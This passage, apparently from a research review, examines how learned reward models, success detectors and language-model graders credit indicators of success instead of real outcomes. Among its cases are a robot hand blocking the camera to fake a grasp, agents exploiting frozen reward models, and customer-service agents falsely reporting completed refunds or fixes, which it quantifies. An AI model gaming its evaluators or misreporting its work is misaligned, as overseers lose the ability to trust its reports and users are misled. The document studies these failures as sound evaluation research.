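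Surprisingly, a policy trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward when the environment had two goals, with blocks in both corners. The model gave about 0 for reaching a block and slightly less than 0 otherwise. These values are wrong, but reaching a block still earned a higher reward than wandering about.

More generally, many different reward functions favour the same behaviour. Suppose $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Replacing a reward $R$ with

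$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

leaves the best policy unchanged. When we add up the discounted rewards over an attempt, each intermediate $\Phi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. A reward model could therefore respond strongly to a score display through a term of this kind without encouraging any different behaviour, and a saliency map would still highlight the display. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, address this by converting a learned reward into a simpler equivalent one before visualising it. They found that the result was often much easier to understand.

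The gridworld shortcut could still do serious harm in other environments. Michaud and colleagues imagine one with an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent following the learned reward would go to that object and earn nothing under the true reward. They did not build this environment, but the result with the erased block makes their prediction fairly likely to be correct.

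### Seaquest's score and Breakout's ball

The Atari reward models received the four latest frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, and predicted whether the player had just scored. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, the occlusion maps mostly highlighted the ball. This makes sense because the ball can only be about to score when it is near the bricks, and probably is if it is also moving towards them. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and shoots enemies, the score display affected the predictions most consistently.

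Breakout also displays a score, and Michaud and colleagues traced the difference between the two games to timing. In Seaquest, the new score appears in the same step as the reward, so a network that sees the last four frames can detect a reward from the change in the score's pixels, without reading the digits. In Breakout, the display changes one step after the reward. The old score is still showing when the network has to predict a reward of 1, and by the time the digits change, the correct answer is usually 0 again.

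Removing the score from the screen confirmed the difference. The Breakout model still predicted 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest model's output became very noisy.

Breakout's protection probably depends on how the model was trained. Here every step had its own label, so a one-step delay made the display useless. Christiano and colleagues instead fitted rewards to comparisons of 25-step clips, and only the total over each clip affected the fit. A counter that updates one step late would still give nearly the right total, with errors only for points scored at the edges of a clip, so the delay may not protect a model trained on comparisons.

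### What happened to policies without the score

Michaud and colleagues also trained policies for 10 million steps on the true and the learned rewards, with and without the score on the screen. The reward models had all learned from screens that showed the score. The returns below are true game returns, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Game and screen | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
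|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |

Removing the score in Seaquest cut the return of the policy trained on the learned reward by 24 percent and that of the policy trained on the true reward by 47 percent. If losing the display had severely impaired the reward model, the learned-reward policy should have lost more than the true-reward policy. In Breakout, where the reward model did not use the score, the learned-reward policy lost 37 percent and the true-reward policy 28 percent. Training on the noisy Seaquest reward still produced a policy that was better than random.

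Removing the score confounds the comparison because it changes the policy's input as well as the reward model's. The environment computes the true reward without using the screen, so a worse reward cannot explain the fall from 1746 to 934. The policy may have been using the displayed score, or the fall may reflect variation between runs, since the table gives one return per condition and no measure of spread.

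Other studies of policies give mixed evidence. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving forwards. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer could still reach the target reward on the training levels. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised average results on 11 unseen levels from 1052 to 1141 for one network design and from 1130 to 1250 for another. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), changing the colour of Breakout's score display and the wall above it had no measurable effect on trained agents. Recolouring a display is a milder change than removing it, but the result gives some reason to suspect that Breakout's fall from 360.3 to 258.5 had little to do with lost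 information.

The study is strong evidence that the Seaquest reward model depended on its score display, but its returns are only weak evidence that this dependence damages a policy. The more basic reason is that the player can change the displayed score only by scoring, so a reward model that depends on the display gives the right reward as long as the display is there. Removing the display tests what happens when the indicator is missing. Testing for the more dangerous error, rewarding the indicator without the outcome, would require making the digits change when nothing had been hit.

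Michaud and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their tools, which flag many changes in output that have no effect on behaviour. They also warn that saliency maps can miss real problems and give developers a false sense of security.

### Blacking out the display

Earlier researchers had avoided the problem by hiding the score. Christiano and colleagues blanked out the score, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider, and the speedometer in Enduro. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, replaced the score with a black background in nine games.

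*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) masked the most on-screen information. Its method, T-REX, takes 12 recorded games ranked from worst to best and fits a reward function that gives higher totals to the better ones. The researchers hid the score and the number of lives in all eight of their games, because a network might otherwise learn only to count the digits in the score. They also hid the sector number and enemy count in Beam Rider, the lower half of the dashboard in Enduro, the power level and inventory in Hero, and the oxygen meter and count of rescued divers in Seaquest.

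Brown and colleagues had already published occlusion-style maps of their reward functions when Michaud and colleagues wrote that they believed they were the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions. To make the maps, Brown and colleagues covered each 3-by-3 patch with the background colour and measured the change in predicted reward. With Seaquest's score hidden, the model depended mainly on nearby enemies and the player's submarine. The training labels also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison with the model that depended on the display, but it shows that a network can learn to use relevant parts of the game when the easy cue is missing.

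A mask can leave some indicators of success visible. The Enduro map still showed some dependence on the odometer, even though half the dashboard was masked. In Breakout, the model gave its highest reward to a screen with many bricks gone and its lowest to one with the wall intact, and most of the weight was on the remaining bricks. The wall is in effect a second scoreboard, and masking it would remove the game itself. This did no harm in Breakout, presumably because the only way to remove a brick is to hit it. The T-REX policy averaged 221.3 points, while the best recorded game had scored 32.

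The results were worse in Pong, where Brown and colleagues report that the reward model learned to give higher rewards to longer games that neither side clearly won. When play is poor, longer games probably reflect better play, so length would predict the ranking. The resulting policy still did slightly better than the best recording (an average of −2.0 against −6), but it lost more points than it won.

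Hiding cues can also change the task. Christiano and colleagues found that the end of an episode gives information about success, since a robot's episode ends when it falls and a game's ends when the player dies. They therefore stopped sending this signal and replaced it with a penalty that the agent had to learn. Ibarz and colleagues did much the same, and their Seaquest agents never learned to come up for air. The penalty for dying was small, and the agents gained more from the extra time to shoot when they stayed underwater.

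A mask that hides the score must also be identical in the expert demonstrations and the agent's own frames. Ibarz and colleagues accidentally blanked the score slightly differently in the two, and the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. The mismatch was in the policy's input, not the reward model's, but it shows how much a network can depend on a few pixels that no player would notice.

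### Policies trained against a frozen reward model

The clearest evidence of harm in these games comes from experiments in which the score was already hidden. Ibarz and colleagues normally kept collecting comparisons and updating the reward model while the agent trained. In a separate test, they froze the final reward model from their best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. This gave the new agent a fully trained reward model from the start, which could make learning easier.

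The frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game than the one updated during training, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agents found behaviour that the reward model overvalued, so the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true game score collapsed. This can happen without human misjudgement, since in most of these experiments a program supplied the comparisons using the true game score.

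Ibarz and colleagues attribute the weakness to timing. The learned reward matched the true one quite well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25. A model that gives reward slightly too early, for example when the player approaches a valuable object, produces about the right total in ordinary play. But an agent could collect that reward many times by repeatedly approaching and retreating, without ever taking the object.

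The reward models that were updated during training had loopholes too, and in some runs the true score temporarily fell while the predicted reward rose. But once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips sent for comparison and lost to better play. Exploitation persisted only with frozen models. Christiano and colleagues had seen a milder version of this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

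Masking the score removes one cue that is very easy to learn, but the frozen models were still exploitable with the score hidden.

Human judges can add an indicator of their own. In the Pong and Breakout runs with human labels, the judges prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. Christiano and colleagues' written instructions to their own contractors for Breakout had listed hitting the ball alongside breaking the blocks. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In games that require exploration, judges preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere, which trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless movements.

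### On-screen text in newer game rewards

Recent systems often have to judge success from the display, because commercial games rarely give outside programs access to their internal state. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini model that follows written instructions in 3D games. In many of these games, its developers test for success by running text recognition on pop-ups and menus. Where possible, they now require the text to stay on the screen for several seconds. In some tasks they also limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing. Both rules reduce accidental passes, but the developers still treat the text as proof of success.

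The same developers use Gemini as a reward model in ASKA, a game that the agent had not trained on. Gemini scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The original agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and after repeated training on its own scored attempts it succeeded at all of them. Gemini supplied both the training scores and these results, so the success rate would rise whether the agent got better at the tasks or at producing videos that Gemini overrates. In a related run, people gave the trained agent instructions by hand, and it progressed much further through the game than the original agent. This is better evidence and makes it unlikely that the gains were all illusory, but it doesn't establish which parts of the video Gemini relied on. Some ASKA tasks, such as opening a menu, leave little room for this problem because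 what appears on the screen is the outcome itself.

*VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation* (Schmid and Frosio, 2026) reports a case in which a vision-language model took a display as proof of an event. Schmid and Frosio showed several models five frames from Wreckfest, a demolition-derby game, and asked whether the car was hitting the side barrier. A "CRITICAL DAMAGE" warning stayed on screen throughout. Nemotron2-12B answered yes and cited the warning as evidence. Qwen-3.5 correctly reasoned that the damage must have happened earlier, because the warning was already there in the first frame, but failed to detect that the car was touching the barrier. Nemotron apparently gave the right answer for a bad reason, and scoring only the answers would have ranked it above Qwen-3.5, which interpreted the warning correctly.

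These are single examples, and Schmid and Frosio do not measure how often warnings mislead the models. Their main measurements come from Trackmania, a racing game with simpler graphics. The best model overall, ChatGPT-5.4, recognised 91.7 percent of the frames in which the car was hitting a barrier, but only 56.8 percent of the hits it reported had happened. The study does not separate errors caused by on-screen information from ordinary visual errors.

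## Camera views and progress estimates in robotics

A robot usually has no score display, so a person or a model has to judge its success from camera images, and a failed attempt can look successful in them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post about work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so the evaluators who compared its clips saw what looked like a grasp.

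This works because a camera image records the direction of each object but not its distance. A hand well in front of an object can cover the same part of the image as a hand gripping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so evaluators could estimate depth. OpenAI reports that this solved the problem, but gives no success rates before or after the change.

The human evaluators here rewarded the appearance of a grasp, so their labels were wrong, unlike those in Seaquest. More comparisons from the same view would have repeated the mistake, but the white lines gave the evaluators new evidence.

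### Success detectors

Reviewing every attempt by hand takes a lot of work, so many robotics projects now give the recording and the written instruction to a vision-language model. A success detector returns one verdict on the whole attempt. A progress reward model estimates how much of the task is complete, usually for every frame. Developers can use verdicts to count successes or filter training data, and they can use progress estimates to reward a policy long before it first succeeds.

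Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a recent success detector. It receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. It does not write an explanation. It computes a score for each of two possible answers, $z_1$ for "true" and $z_0$ for "false", and converts them into a probability of success:

$$p = \frac{e^{(z_1+b_1)/\tau}}{e^{(z_0+b_0)/\tau}+e^{(z_1+b_1)/\tau}}$$

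The constants $b_0$, $b_1$ and $\tau$ (set to 0.9) adjust the scores so that the probabilities match real success rates more closely. A dropped object, a wrong placement or an unfinished attempt counts as a failure.

The detector had a balanced accuracy of 95.2 percent on 268 held-out attempts by a type of robot it had trained on. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the detector recognises, so guessing would give 50 percent. On 459 attempts from unfamiliar labs and robot set-ups, the detector scored 78.2 percent. The general model that Chen started from scored 88.1 and 79.4 percent, so the robot training helped only on the familiar type of robot.

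When Chen gave the detector only the final frame of the unfamiliar attempts, the probability that a random success outscored a random failure fell from 0.890 to 0.776. The earlier frames may have helped because the object was hidden in the last one, or because successful robots move in a recognisable way. If the second explanation is right, the detector relies partly on an indicator of success, and this experiment cannot rule that out.

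*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77 percent balanced accuracy, although stronger models have appeared since. All five detectors fine-tuned to recognise robot failures scored below the general models they came from, two of them by less than half a point. No detector exceeded 60 percent on an assembly task board, where success can depend on whether small parts have made contact.

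One of the sources contains 30 staged kitchen failures and no successes, so a detector's false-positive rate is the share it passes. Gemma-4-31B-it passed 27 percent, GPT-4o 47 percent, Gemini 3 Flash 60 percent and RoboReward-8B all of them. These figures are rough, since Gemini's rate was 43 percent in another run with more deterministic settings. RoboFAC-7B passed none, but it also rejected 28 of 30 successful attempts from another source.

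The reasoning Gemma wrote before its verdicts suggests why it passed some failures. In one kitchen video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl and answered that the task had succeeded. It also labeled a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. Navasardyan and colleagues interpret such errors as Gemma scoring the approach rather than the outcome. They read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol, so they cannot estimate how common this is.

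*RoboReward* (2026) shows a similar error by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robots. A robot instructed to pull out a drawer collapsed beside the handle and left the drawer closed, but the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5. It gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that did open the drawer.

### Progress that follows the clock

Progress models can learn an additional shortcut because their training labels usually measure time. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines progress at frame $t$ of an expert demonstration with $T$ frames as $t/T$. Nobody has to watch the video to produce this label, and it is reasonable for a demonstration that moves steadily towards success.

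But the label depends only on the frame's position in the video. A model that can infer how much of the recording has elapsed can predict the label perfectly without using information about the object. It can also use the arm's movements, since reaching, lifting and carrying occur in the same order in every demonstration. These methods cause errors only when an attempt fails, because time still passes and the arm may continue its usual motion without the object.

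Suppose a robot has to put an apple in a bowl, and we record ten frames. It reaches for the apple, grasps it and lifts it during the first five. At frame six the apple falls back to where it started. The empty gripper continues to the bowl and opens above it at frame ten. A model that follows time and a model that tracks the apple might give these scores:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
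|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows time | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Tracks the apple | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the policy's reward is the sum of these scores, the policy receives 5.5 from the first model and 2.0 from the second. A steady success would receive 5.5 from both, so the policy earns no extra reward from the time-following model for holding on to the apple. The two models give the same scores on successful demonstrations, so a test that uses only those cannot distinguish them.

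Detecting the drop matters even more if a model compares neighbouring frames and adds up the changes. Suppose it gives 0.4 for each grasp and lift but doesn't detect when the apple falls. A policy that lifts and drops the apple five times scores 2.0, twice the full score for putting it in the bowl.

### Shuffling the frames

Ma and colleagues found the shortcut in a model they had not trained on progress labels. When they showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a video with its frames in order and asked for the percentage complete at each frame, it tended to produce steadily rising numbers regardless of the quality of the attempt. They suspect the model had learned from ordinary video data to rely on chronology.

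Their remedy, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames before the model estimates the percentages. A frame's position then no longer shows when it occurred, so the model has to use what the frame shows. The first frame stays in place as an anchor, because many robot videos look equally plausible played backwards. The researchers use 30 frames per video and put the estimates back in time order afterwards.

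They measure the result by the rank correlation between the predicted values and the true order of the frames, which they call value-order correlation (VOC). A VOC of 1 means the values rise throughout the video. VOC should be high for a successful demonstration and lower for a failed attempt, since failed attempts often contain pauses, repetitions and irregular movements that are hard to put in order.

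GVL can therefore serve as a success detector that rejects any attempt with a VOC below 0.5. Ma and colleagues tested this on six simulated two-armed tasks, using 1,000 attempts per task from policies that succeeded about half the time. They compared it with SuccessVQA, which prompts the model with the whole video and a direct question about whether the robot succeeded.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
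|---|---|---|---|
| GVL, no example | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GVL, one example | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| SuccessVQA | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| SuccessVQA with written reasoning | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Without shuffling, the VOC values for successes and failures looked largely the same, which is good evidence that shuffling removed a real shortcut. But VOC measures whether the frames form a recognisable sequence. If a robot moved smoothly towards the wrong bowl, GVL could still put the frames in perfect order and pass the attempt.

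Shuffling may also matter less for newer models. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested whether Gemini 3.8 Flash could tell when progress rose or fell. It scored 0.528 with GVL, 0.564 when it saw the frames in order, and 0.621 when it compared two neighbouring frames at a time. These scores don't isolate the effect of shuffling, because the prompts for the last two methods also warned against treating elapsed time as progress. Still, they suggest that such a warning can now partly replace shuffling.

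### Rewinding the video

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) changes the training labels so that progress sometimes falls. It plays a successful demonstration up to a random frame $i$ and then runs it backwards for $k$ frames. If the forward part shows a robot picking up a cup, the reversed part looks somewhat as if the robot is losing its grip on the cup. In a ten-frame video that reverses after frame six for three frames, the labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

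If $R$ is the predicted progress, $o_{1:t}$ are the frames so far and $z$ is the instruction, training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R([o_{1:i},\,o_{i-1:i-t}],z)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2$$

The first sum covers the forward part and the second covers the reversed part. A model that only counts frames now makes large errors in the second sum. Another term trains the model to predict zero progress for videos that do not match the instruction.

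Zhang and colleagues also mark only the first frame with a code for its position in the sequence. Networks of this kind normally receive such a code for every frame, but the researchers warn that the model could "cheat" by predicting progress from the codes.

They tested both choices on 17 simulated tasks the model had not trained on. For each task they collected two failed attempts, two near-successes and two successes from policies in training, and checked whether the average rewards were in the right order. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was always right.

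| Version | Correlation with time, successful demonstrations | Ranking of failed, near-successful and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Position code on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The last row shows that adding the position codes raised the model's score on videos of successful demonstrations but made it worse at ranking failures, so a test on successful demonstrations can be misleading. The best competing method scored only 0.47 on the ranking test.

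After 100,000 training steps on eight new simulated tasks, policies trained with ReWiND succeeded about 79 percent of the time, roughly twice as often as those trained with the best competing reward model. On five tasks with a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised average success from 12 to 68 percent. However, the policies also received a bonus for real success, and in the robot experiments a human supervisor confirmed each success. The bonus alone was nearly useless in simulation, so the progress reward clearly helped, but these results do not establish that a policy could safely train on the progress reward alone.

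A rewound video also differs from a real accident. Liang and colleagues point out that a dropped object falls forward in time, whereas rewinding teaches the model to lower its score when a video plays backwards. In our apple example, the arm continues towards the bowl after the drop, but a rewound demonstration would show it returning the apple to the table and letting go. The ranking test used real failed attempts, so training on rewound videos does transfer to real failures to some extent, but the test does not measure how often ReWiND detects a drop.

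### Failed attempts that look like progress

Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K to measure such cases directly. The benchmark contains 1,117 videos of real robots controlled by learned policies, covering 52 tasks. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed, failed or undone, and the resulting reference score falls when the robot loses progress.

To measure false credit, the researchers took 34 failed attempts in which the robot made the right motion without the required effect, or violated a condition such as using the correct object or destination. They counted how many received a final score at least as high as the median score for completed attempts at the same task. This gives a false-positive rate at a fairly strict threshold, since up to half of the completed attempts can score below it. The table also gives the models' recall and precision in detecting moments when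 progress fell, with the general-purpose models (GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5) shown each video in order.

| Model | Correlation with time on successes | False credit | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 3% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 6% | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 9% | 26% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 12% | 24% | 70% |
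| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 50% | 27% | 28% |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 56% | 50% | 11% |
| VLAC-8B | 0.414 | 72% | 29% | 12% |

With only 34 attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 percent is one video, but the gap between the top four and the bottom three is large. The best models are already useful for selecting good attempts. When Robometer ranked all the attempts by final score, every attempt in the top tenth was a full success, compared with 47 percent in a random selection.

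The same models are much less reliable as a source of reward during an attempt. None detected drops in the reference score both often and accurately. This is partly because of the labels. About half of the drops mark the end of a failed try, when the reference score removes temporary credit granted by a rule, so a model that never gave this credit would count as missing the drop. But the models also missed many drops that were clearly visible in the video. In one attempt, the robot knocked over a bookshelf it had been filling, and two of nine models ended with higher scores than before.

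Wrong placements were harder to detect than drops. General-purpose models predicted a fall in progress much more often after a drop than they did overall, but they hardly did so after a placement in the wrong location. In one video, the robot released a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full progress. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement doesn't interrupt the usual motion, so a model must compare the destination with the instruction to find the error.

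Elapsed time has a perfect correlation of 1.000 on successful attempts, higher than any model, but it would also give every failed attempt full credit. Among the models in the table, those with higher correlations still tended to give less false credit, probably because stronger models do better at both. A high correlation can therefore indicate general ability, but it cannot show that a model is tracking the task. On attempts that failed, stopped short or lost progress, 17 of 27 evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the task in more than half of cases, although the typical difference was small.

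### Views that hide the outcome

Even a model that tracks the object needs a camera view that shows it clearly. Ma and colleagues used GVL's progress estimates to decide which actions a real robot should imitate most strongly. For opening a drawer and removing gears, the overhead camera did not show enough detail to judge progress. The resulting policies succeeded in 4 out of 10 trials on the drawer task and 4.67 on the gear task, compared with 6 and 7 for ordinary imitation. With clearer views, the estimates usually helped.

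Liang and colleagues compared good and poor camera views of the same attempts. With the poor views, 24 of 26 evaluators were worse at detecting rises and falls. They also tested evaluators on 22 videos that showed no evidence of the task. When asked whether the second of two neighbouring frames showed more or less progress, six of seven general-purpose models answered "more" in 55 to 99 percent of cases. The prompt allowed no third answer, so these answers do not mean that the models were confident. When the models could instead score the whole video, their scores stayed almost constant, which is sensible. But none of the evaluators could report that the evidence was missing.

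With three camera views instead of one, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for recognising rises and falls improved from 0.635 to 0.727. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views as tiles in a single image, did not improve.

A model can also misjudge an attempt when it has a camera view that shows the failure. In one *FailBench* attempt, a gripper never closed on a bunch of grapes, but from one camera the grapes appeared to be between its jaws. Two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and classified the attempt as a success. The evaluators in 2017 had made a similar mistake when they took a hand in front of an object for a grasp.

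## Language-model graders and the agent's own report

A robot can change a camera image only by moving, but an agent that browses the web or serves customers also writes text. Its grader usually reads that text along with the evidence of what happened, and the text can include a claim that the task is complete.

### What the grader receives

A full record contains the instruction and the agent's actions. It also contains the environment's responses, such as screenshots, page text or tool outputs, which are evidence of what happened, and the agent's reasoning and messages, which are the agent's account of it.

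Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the agent looks up the order and replies that it has issued the refund, but never calls the refund tool. Every tool output in the record is accurate, so the missing call is the only sign of failure. A grader that reads the full record will detect the failure only if it checks for that call, and one that reads only the request and the reply can't detect it.

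An agent can claim completion in its reasoning for a step, in a message halfway through a conversation, or in its final message. Some agents also write a "success" status to a database. Removing the final message therefore may not remove the claim.

Lù and colleagues compared several ways of presenting the record to the grader. One existing design provides the agent's reasoning and actions together with the final screen. Another provides a summary, written by a second language model, of how the page changed at each step. Their own simpler design provides the agent's steps and either a screenshot or a text outline of the final page. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, precision was 64.5 percent and recall 78.3 percent with the screenshot, 61.5 and 86.1 percent with the outline, and 60.7 and 73.9 percent with neither. Without the final page, the grader had to infer the result from what the agent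 did and wrote. Precision was only slightly lower in that case, which suggests that this grader made little use of the page to catch failures.

### Web tasks with expert labels

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 trajectories from four language-model agents on 351 web tasks, such as shopping, posting on a forum and updating records in office software. Six experts labelled whether each attempt succeeded. Two experts separately labelled some of the attempts and agreed on 89.3 percent of them, so even a very good grader would disagree with some labels.

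Lù and colleagues tested 12 graders, counting the same model with a different input as a separate grader. The most precise was GPT-4o with the text outline, at 69.8 percent precision and 83.1 percent recall, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed had failed. The benchmarks' own programmed checks had a precision of 83.8 percent but missed many real successes.

Errors of this size can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, one of the set's five benchmarks, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3 percent of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33.3 percent. The GPT-4o grader put them at 50.0 and 52.6 percent, which reverses their order. The grader overestimated most agents, but it underestimated two on a set of harder office tasks.

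Some of these errors came directly from the agent's account. In one office task, the user asked for a search filter that included a particular ID. The agent tried and failed several times to apply the filter, then wrote in its reasoning that it had. The grader repeated this claim and passed the attempt. In another task, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened the second product in the first row but described it as the requested one, and the grader accepted the description.

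A similar error in a shopping task had a different cause. The user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found it, put it in the cart and stopped. Its final message accurately said that the cereal was in the cart, but the grader wrote that the agent had purchased it. The grader overlooked the difference between the instruction and the report, perhaps because the rest of the attempt had gone well.

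Both kinds of error fit a broader tendency, sometimes called agreement bias, for graders to approve of what an agent has done. Lù and colleagues give examples of each kind but no counts, so the benchmark does not show how many attempts graders wrongly passed because the agent claimed to have completed the task.

### How often customer-service agents report false success

Advani studied completion claims directly, using 9,876 published trajectories from tau2-bench. In these trajectories, models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, handle simulated airline, retail and telecom support.

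Advani sorted the 1,730 failed attempts by applying two sets of text patterns to the agent's last message. One set matches phrases that report completion, such as "has been processed" or "you're all set". The other matches admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person. A failed attempt counts as a false success if only the completion patterns match, as an honest failure if only the admission patterns match, and as ambiguous if both sets match or neither does.

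| Domain | Failed attempts | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These percentages are shares of failures. Most attempts succeeded, so false successes made up about 6 percent of all attempts. Their share of failures varied widely by model, from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, but in the false successes it tended to produce arguments that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

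The patterns do not show that the action reported in the message never happened. An agent might cancel a booking against company policy and then truthfully report the cancellation. The final database would be wrong and the message would match a completion pattern, so this would count as a false success. Such cases are harder for a grader to detect than an invented refund, because the record contains the action and the grader has to recognize that it was wrong.

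In telecom support, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, for example by looking at the phone. If the agent falsely claims to have fixed the phone, the customer might reply that it still doesn't work. This could explain the low share of false successes, though Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis. Telecom tasks also differ from refunds and bookings in many other ways, and the domain had only 15 false successes.

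### Measuring a grader with AUROC

Precision and the false-positive rate depend on how strict a grader is. If a grader returns a score, raising the score needed to pass makes it stricter, so a single pair of rates does not fully describe its ability. Advani instead used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of false successes a grader flags against the share of real successes it wrongly flags, at every possible passing score.

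The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{false}} = s_{\text{real}})$$

For example, suppose a grader gives two false successes suspicion scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and two real successes 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each false success with each real one gives four pairs, and the false success has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A grader that guesses has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every false success above every real success has an AUROC of 1. A value below 0.5 means the grader tends to give real successes higher suspicion scores than false ones.

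Advani asked five graders whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were. An answer of "completed" with a confidence of 0.9 became a suspicion score of 0.1, and "not completed" with the same confidence became 0.9. The test used 295 trajectories, with roughly equal numbers of false successes, real successes and honest failures. The graders answered under five prompts: the full record, the record without the closing message, the record with a checklist, the record without the agent's prose, and the record with an instruction to go through it turn by turn. Three graders also received the benchmark's own description of the task, including the expected actions.

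| Grader | Full record | No closing message | Checklist | No agent prose | Turn by turn | Expected actions given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.590 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.517 | 0.545 | 0.535 | – |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.479 | 0.500 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.494 | 0.545 | 0.458 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.522 | 0.550 | 0.513 | – |

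No AUROC exceeded 0.65, and many were close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing. With about 100 attempts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the differences between prompts are too small to interpret.

Deleting the agent's closing message raised the graders' AUROC by only 0.03 on average, and lowered it for DeepSeek-R1. Removing all of the agent's prose helped even less, raising AUROC by 0.016 on average. The graders judged these outcomes badly even when they had no claims to read, so the closing message was not the main reason for these results.

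It is surprising that the list of expected actions did not help more, because a grader could in principle compare it with the tool calls one by one. One possible reason is that the graders could not see some of the details that distinguished a correct action from an incorrect one. Advani's text version of each trajectory cuts tool arguments after 200 characters and tool results after 300, and the graders may have received that version.

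### Whether the claims sway the graders

A grader that relied on agents' completion claims would have an AUROC of about 0.5 for separating false successes from real ones, because agents usually claim completion in both cases. A grader that guessed at random would also score about 0.5, so a poor AUROC does not show that a grader relies on those claims.

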